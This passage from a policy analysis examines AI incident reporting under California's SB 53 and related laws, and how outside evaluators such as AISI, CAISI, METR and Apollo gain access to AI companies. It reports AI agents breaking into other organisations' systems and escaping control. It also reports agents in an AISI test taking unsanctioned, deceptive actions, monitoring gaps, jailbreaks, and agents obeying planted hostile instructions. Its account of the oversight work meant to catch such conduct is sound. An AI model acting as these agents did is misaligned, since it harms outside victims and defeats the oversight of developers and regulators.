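The possible penalty is small for a company of OpenAI's size. Three violations would cost at most $3 million. If a court counted each of the four missing tiers as a separate violation for each of the three releases, the maximum would be $12 million.

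The complaint also shows a weakness in letting companies write the rules they must follow. If OpenAI had promised only to "consider" loss of control, the Midas Project would have had much less to complain about. Strictly enforcing promises therefore gives other developers a reason to make vaguer ones, unless the state sets a minimum standard.

There is little evidence yet about how strictly California will enforce SB 53. In February, after the Midas Project complained about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex model, the attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Mission Local reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta later announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. In November he sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. As of 20 November, there was no public sign that a court had imposed a penalty under SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan,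 who chairs the Assembly committee on privacy and consumer protection, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

### What confidentiality offers, and what it costs

Under SB 53, incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use, and whistleblower reports are exempt from California's Public Records Act, so journalists and researchers can't use that act to obtain them. The legislature reasoned that releasing them could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident.

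Confidentiality should also make companies more candid, since an engineer may describe a security hole more fully if criminals and competitors won't read the report. In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026), the business professor Timothy Laseter warns that companies may hide weaknesses if they expect a report to lead automatically to punishment or a shutdown.

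SB 53 removes only part of this fear, because it offers companies no relief comparable to what American pilots can get by reporting promptly. The attorney general, who can sue developers, also apparently has access to incident reports, since the law lets the attorney general pass them to other parts of government. A developer that has been careless still has a reason to argue that an event falls outside the definition.

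The public cannot compare companies or check what they report. Arnold and Llerena note that much of the useful analysis of the Hugging Face breach came from outside government, including employees of OpenAI's competitors.

When a developer reports an incident only to Cal OES, other developers also miss the warning. If OpenAI had done this, Anthropic might not have searched its own records for similar incidents. The law allows officials to send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but it doesn't list other developers.

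A two-part report could keep most of the benefits of both approaches. The developer would give the state a full account and publish a short notice saying what kind of failure occurred and which safeguard didn't work. The notice would need careful editing, since even a brief description of an unfixed weakness could help an attacker.

### What the yearly summaries can show

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report for the governor and legislature with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must do the same for whistleblowers' reports. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* offers an online portal where both developers and members of the public can report incidents. The first annual report could therefore show whether outsiders notice events that companies don't report.

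Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover the breaches by Anthropic's and Meta's agents either, so the first official count of incidents could be very low, or even zero, for a year in which several developers' agents broke into other organisations' computers. Readers could wrongly take that as a sign that the year was safe, or as proof that companies had hidden everything. The summaries would be much easier to interpret if Cal OES also listed the reports that fell short of the definition and explained why.

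Keeping companies anonymous will be difficult because so few train models of this size. If Cal OES described an incident in which a thousand agents attacked a software company, people in the industry would know whose agents they were. Cal OES may therefore have to leave out the details that would be most useful to engineers.

The summaries won't give a rate of incidents, since SB 53 doesn't require developers to report how many tests they run or how much people use their models. If legislators widen the definition of an incident, the count will probably rise even if the models become safer. The law requires a yearly review of the definitions that determine which models and companies it covers, but not of the definition of an incident.

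### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Both laws define a critical safety incident exactly as California's does, according to Arnold and Llerena, so they have the same gap. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks. The laws differ more in how they check developers, according to KTVU's account of the Illinois law, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

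| Law | Reportable incidents | Main check on developers | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The four kinds above | Lawsuits by the attorney general | Frameworks, summaries of risk assessments at release |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same four kinds | The state, without compulsory outside safety audits | Safety frameworks |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same four kinds | Compulsory outside safety audits, the first in the country | Safety frameworks |
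| European Union, AI Act | "Serious incidents", with a separate definition | The European AI Office, with penalties since August 2026 | Little about safety tests |

A shared definition saves developers work, because they can decide once whether an event counts as an incident. It also means that a developer may report the same incident to all three states. If each state publishes an anonymous total, a reader who adds the totals will count that incident three times.

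The European AI Office could learn things that American officials don't. Arnold and Llerena point out that the EU can share confidential information with countries that sign an agreement to protect it. Under such an agreement, an American agency might learn about an American company's failure from the EU.

### California's November proposals

After the summer's breaches, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he asked how to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents". He released the recommendations on 18 November.

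Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists the main proposals. The state would set minimum safety standards, and outside evaluators would test models throughout training, development and use. Companies would report more types of incidents, and officials could order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its successors.

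Several of these ideas address weaknesses in SB 53. Minimum standards would make it harder for a company to avoid violations by promising very little. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed evaluators would give state regulators unredacted findings. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees, who may know about failures and have less to fear from the company.

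The recommendations would also cut the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours. A faster report could help other organisations protect themselves, if officials are allowed to warn them, but it would be more likely to contain mistakes, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's first accounts of their breaches did. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice in urgent cases, followed by a fuller report once the company has dealt with the problem. SB 53 already lets developers amend their reports.

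However, the new powers could discourage reporting. A developer that expects a report to lead to a shutdown has a stronger reason to decide that an incident doesn't qualify for reporting. The proposals limit this risk somewhat. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control to order a shutdown, and the developer could challenge the order in court. Independent evaluators with access to the developer's records would also make incidents harder to hide.

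These proposals are not yet law. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January. The wording of the new incident definition will probably matter more than whether the deadline is 48 hours or 15 days, because developers won't have to report an escape like the one at Hugging Face if the definition still excludes it.

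## Tests by government institutes and independent evaluators

California's November proposals would legally require AI companies to admit outside evaluators. For now, outsiders who want to test an unreleased model nearly always need its developer's consent, because the model runs only on computers the developer controls.

An outside test gives a developer credibility, since customers and politicians have reason to doubt a company that tests its own models. The tester gets to study a model that nobody else outside the company can, and learns what is coming before the public does. In November 2024 the American and British governments' AI institutes published results from their first joint test of a model before its release, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. The model, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 90% of the easiest hacking tasks and 36%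 of those at apprentice level. Jailbreaks also got it to give answers it should have withheld. Anthropic still welcomed the test and called independent testing critical.

Developers have more bargaining power than evaluators because only a few companies train frontier models, and each can choose among several evaluators. An evaluator that offends one developer may lose access to a large share of the models it was set up to study.

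### What a few weeks inside can find

The terms of access determine what a tester can find out. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains that most outside evaluators have sent questions to a model over the internet and studied its answers. This can show what the model is able to do, but not whether the developer's staff would notice if it misbehaved inside the company.

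In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. The employee found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about. One bug left some agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours. METR said another flaw would have been very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems, so a remote tester would probably have missed it.

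The three-week exercise was still short, and METR's account of it doesn't mention any check on whether staff acted on the alerts they received. A fixed end date helps a developer plan but can stop a tester from following up on an unexpected finding. METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI, for example, was planned for two days but grew to six.

Charnock and colleagues recommend combining direct tests of systems, interviews with staff, and internal documents, so that evaluators can check each against the others. For example, a company's written policy may require someone to review every alert, while an engineer says nobody has time to. Payment and publication have caused more argument than the length of visits.

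### What governments choose to test

In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The change left another gap in the evaluation of bias, which developers' release reports also now cover in less detail. By contrast, AISI regularly tests models' hacking abilities on simulated computer networks, and its best-known publication of 2026 came from one of those tests.

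The American institute also dropped "safety" from its name in 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce. That July, President Trump's AI Action Plan called for evaluations of Chinese models, and in September CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek. MeriTalk reports that the administration ordered the evaluation.

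CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. On safety, CAISI found that R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as the American models to follow hostile instructions planted in their work.

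The evaluation also covered the models' performance, cost, censorship and adoption. CAISI reported that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, which may interest buyers but is unrelated to safety. Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, said in NIST's press release that "American AI dominates". South China Morning Post's *Tech war* notes that the report described Chinese models as "adversary AI".

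The choice of DeepSeek is open to criticism because a department whose job includes promoting American business tested a foreign competitor and then celebrated the result. In defence of the choice, many developers were building products on DeepSeek's models and needed to know about their weaknesses. DeepSeek also publishes its weights, so anyone who doubts the scores can run similar tests. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* says the evaluators warned that their findings were preliminary and applied only to the areas they had tested.

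CAISI has kept publishing evaluations of Chinese models, covering Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 after its release in June. For DeepSeek V4, NIST reports that CAISI first reproduced one of the developer's benchmark results to make sure that a faulty set-up wasn't lowering the scores. CAISI put the best American models about eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones.

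DeepSeek was a politically convenient subject for CAISI, but that doesn't make the measurements wrong, and the jailbreak gap is too large to dismiss as spin. The choice of subject does affect which companies have a public record. CAISI could test DeepSeek without asking because the weights were available to download. If CAISI published an equally blunt report on an American developer, that company could refuse to share its next model early.

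### Ten test runs that went wrong

AISI took that risk in August 2026, when it published its *Incident Report* on a hacking test from the month before. During the test, AI agents had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. The report names the models and gives the number of runs, which makes it more useful than most accounts of AI incidents. The rows for individual models below are derived from AISI's totals.

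| Model | Test runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 misbehaved in about 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%. These rates are a poor guide to how either model would behave elsewhere. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained activity, and later agents reused things it left behind, so the runs were not independent. AISI also gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' anti-hacking filters, which ordinary customers can't do. It found no evidence of real-world harm.

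The report was embarrassing for Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models had acted deceptively without being told to. It was also embarrassing for AISI, which admitted that it had set up some of the tasks wrongly, had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and had been slow to reconsider internet access as models improved.

AISI could publish partly because it ran the test itself and held the records, so it didn't need a developer to hand them over or confirm what had happened. As a state body, it also doesn't rely on developers for income, and its job is to find risks of this kind. But it had less choice than this suggests, because its agents had left traces on the code-sharing site GitHub, and strangers had already noticed some of them. If AISI had kept quiet, someone might still have traced the activity to a government computer.

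AISI still depends on developers for access. It describes itself as a "trusted testing partner", and that role is why it can switch off filters. In 2024 it published test results without naming the models. It named two developers in 2026, which suggests that it has become more confident, or that an event involving outside victims made it harder to withhold the names. AISI said it was working with both companies on the investigation and planned to have METR, an outside evaluator, review the incident.

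### Evaluators with company laptops

On 12 September 2026, after the summer's breaches, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting evaluators with lasting access to its offices and internal systems. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same kind of access. Both companies later signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

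The hard part of the negotiations was deciding what reviewers could publish. Both companies had sought significant control over this because they worried about leaking trade secrets, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. To explain a risk, an evaluator may need the details a company most wants to protect, such as how it trains a model.

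On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun work. Six METR employees have company computers, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require redactions in narrow, agreed categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

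METR is the only evaluator with those terms. Anthropic has three tiers of access. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators study a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and don't need approval to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and Goodfire will study what happens inside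 models during training.

| | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People and time** | Six people, with ongoing access promised | A review of one chapter of a risk report | Six people for four months |
| **Access** | Similar to internal risk teams, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | What the chapter on chemical and biological weapons requires | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems; pre-approved staff |
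| **Publication** | No approval needed; narrow redactions | Anthropic must approve | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

An unusual rule in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI bars Apollo from publishing what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish the fact some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from having office gossip presented as fact, but it also gives the company some control over the evidence most likely to contradict its official account.

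*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises OpenAI's choice of four assessors but argues that the programme falls short of what Altman promised. Other researchers made the same complaint to NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. According to NPR, OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

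The critics are right about the wording, since an employee who needed permission to speak to most colleagues would not have ordinary access. But a four-month pilot could still lead to something broader, and Anthropic also started small, with a single METR visitor for three weeks.

Even under METR's terms at Anthropic, scale remains a problem. Anthropic compared its scheme with banking, where government examiners work inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs responded that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of practice, and that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. A small team can find real faults where it has time to look, but a lack of reported faults elsewhere isn't reassuring.

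### How much the public gets to read

An evaluator can learn a great deal and still tell the public almost nothing. Charnock and colleagues compare four levels of public disclosure.

| Level | What the public learns | Appeal to the developer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | Nothing, not even that a review took place | Almost no risk of leaks or bad publicity | No public pressure to fix problems |
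| Statement that a review occurred | Who was reviewed, when and for what purpose | Some credit for openness, with findings kept private | People may mistake a review for a pass |
| Summary report | Scope, main findings, limits and recommendations | Less sensitive detail to check and remove | Readers can't judge the evidence |
| Detailed report | Methods, evidence and reasoning as well | The most credible praise, if the findings are good | More risk of exposing secrets and weaknesses |

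Developers may be less willing to give evaluators access if more of the findings will be made public. Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause as one way to persuade nervous companies. The clause would let the developer block publication of the findings, but the evaluator would still announce that the review had taken place.

Announcing a review may be useful even if the developer blocks publication of the results. Suppose that ten developers host reviews, and the four whose reviews find serious faults block publication. If nobody announces the reviews, outsiders can't distinguish those four from companies that never had one. If the evaluators announce all ten, the public can see that only six reports were published and draw its own conclusions about the other four. However, a developer that expects bad results may then refuse to host a review.

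The risk of lawsuits also makes developers reluctant to host outside evaluators. An American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, so a developer has reason to fear that an evaluator's notes could end up in court. Charnock and colleagues point out that as long as hosting is voluntary, companies that host evaluators take on legal and reputational risks that others avoid. A developer that arranges reviews one at a time can also invite evaluators only when it expects good results.

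Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months, with the evaluator keeping editorial control and stating whether redactions affect its conclusions. Practice has fallen well short of this. OpenAI could cut material from METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, and some supporting context was removed from a wider METR report on risks at four developers with no mark to show where.

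Another METR study, published on 5 November, drew on about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its researchers, under an arrangement that predated the embedded programme. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

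Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the company's extensive redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing exactly what was speeding up research would show competitors how to go faster, which would make the risks worse (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his post). The argument is reasonable, but it also suits a company about to sell shares. Readers have to trust METR's judgement on the central number, though they know that an outsider produced it and that the company wasn't free to rewrite it.

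### Who pays, and who chooses

Anthropic's stated conditions for evaluators include owning no shares in the company they assess and not depending on it financially. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to models.

Critics answer that evaluators can depend on developers for more than money. METR uses the free access for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so a developer could hurt METR by withdrawing it. METR has admitted that concern for good relations influenced some of its drafting. Experts also told Reuters that evaluators' independence is in doubt because Anthropic and OpenAI choose them, as CNA reports. A developer can therefore invite the evaluators it finds easiest to work with.

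Other evaluators have closer commercial links. Anthropic is also working with Accenture, a commercial consultancy. Goodfire's findings at OpenAI are meant mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is decent evidence of independence, but the possibility of a future purchase could still create a conflict of interest.

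Charnock and colleagues suggest borrowing rules from other industries that would require evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and prevent their pay from depending on their findings. Evaluators might also have to wait before taking a job with a company they had assessed, as some senior American bank examiners must for a year. OpenAI's programme includes rules on conflicts and waiting periods. Few people are qualified to do this work, and many of them have worked for a developer or know people who do. Stricter rules would shrink the group further, so Charnock and colleagues consider a complete ban on past connections impractical.

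None of these rules changes who picks the evaluator. A public body could pick the evaluator instead and fund the work through a levy on every frontier developer. Evaluators would then have less reason to please the companies they assess, but more reason to please the government, which might favour some companies over others.
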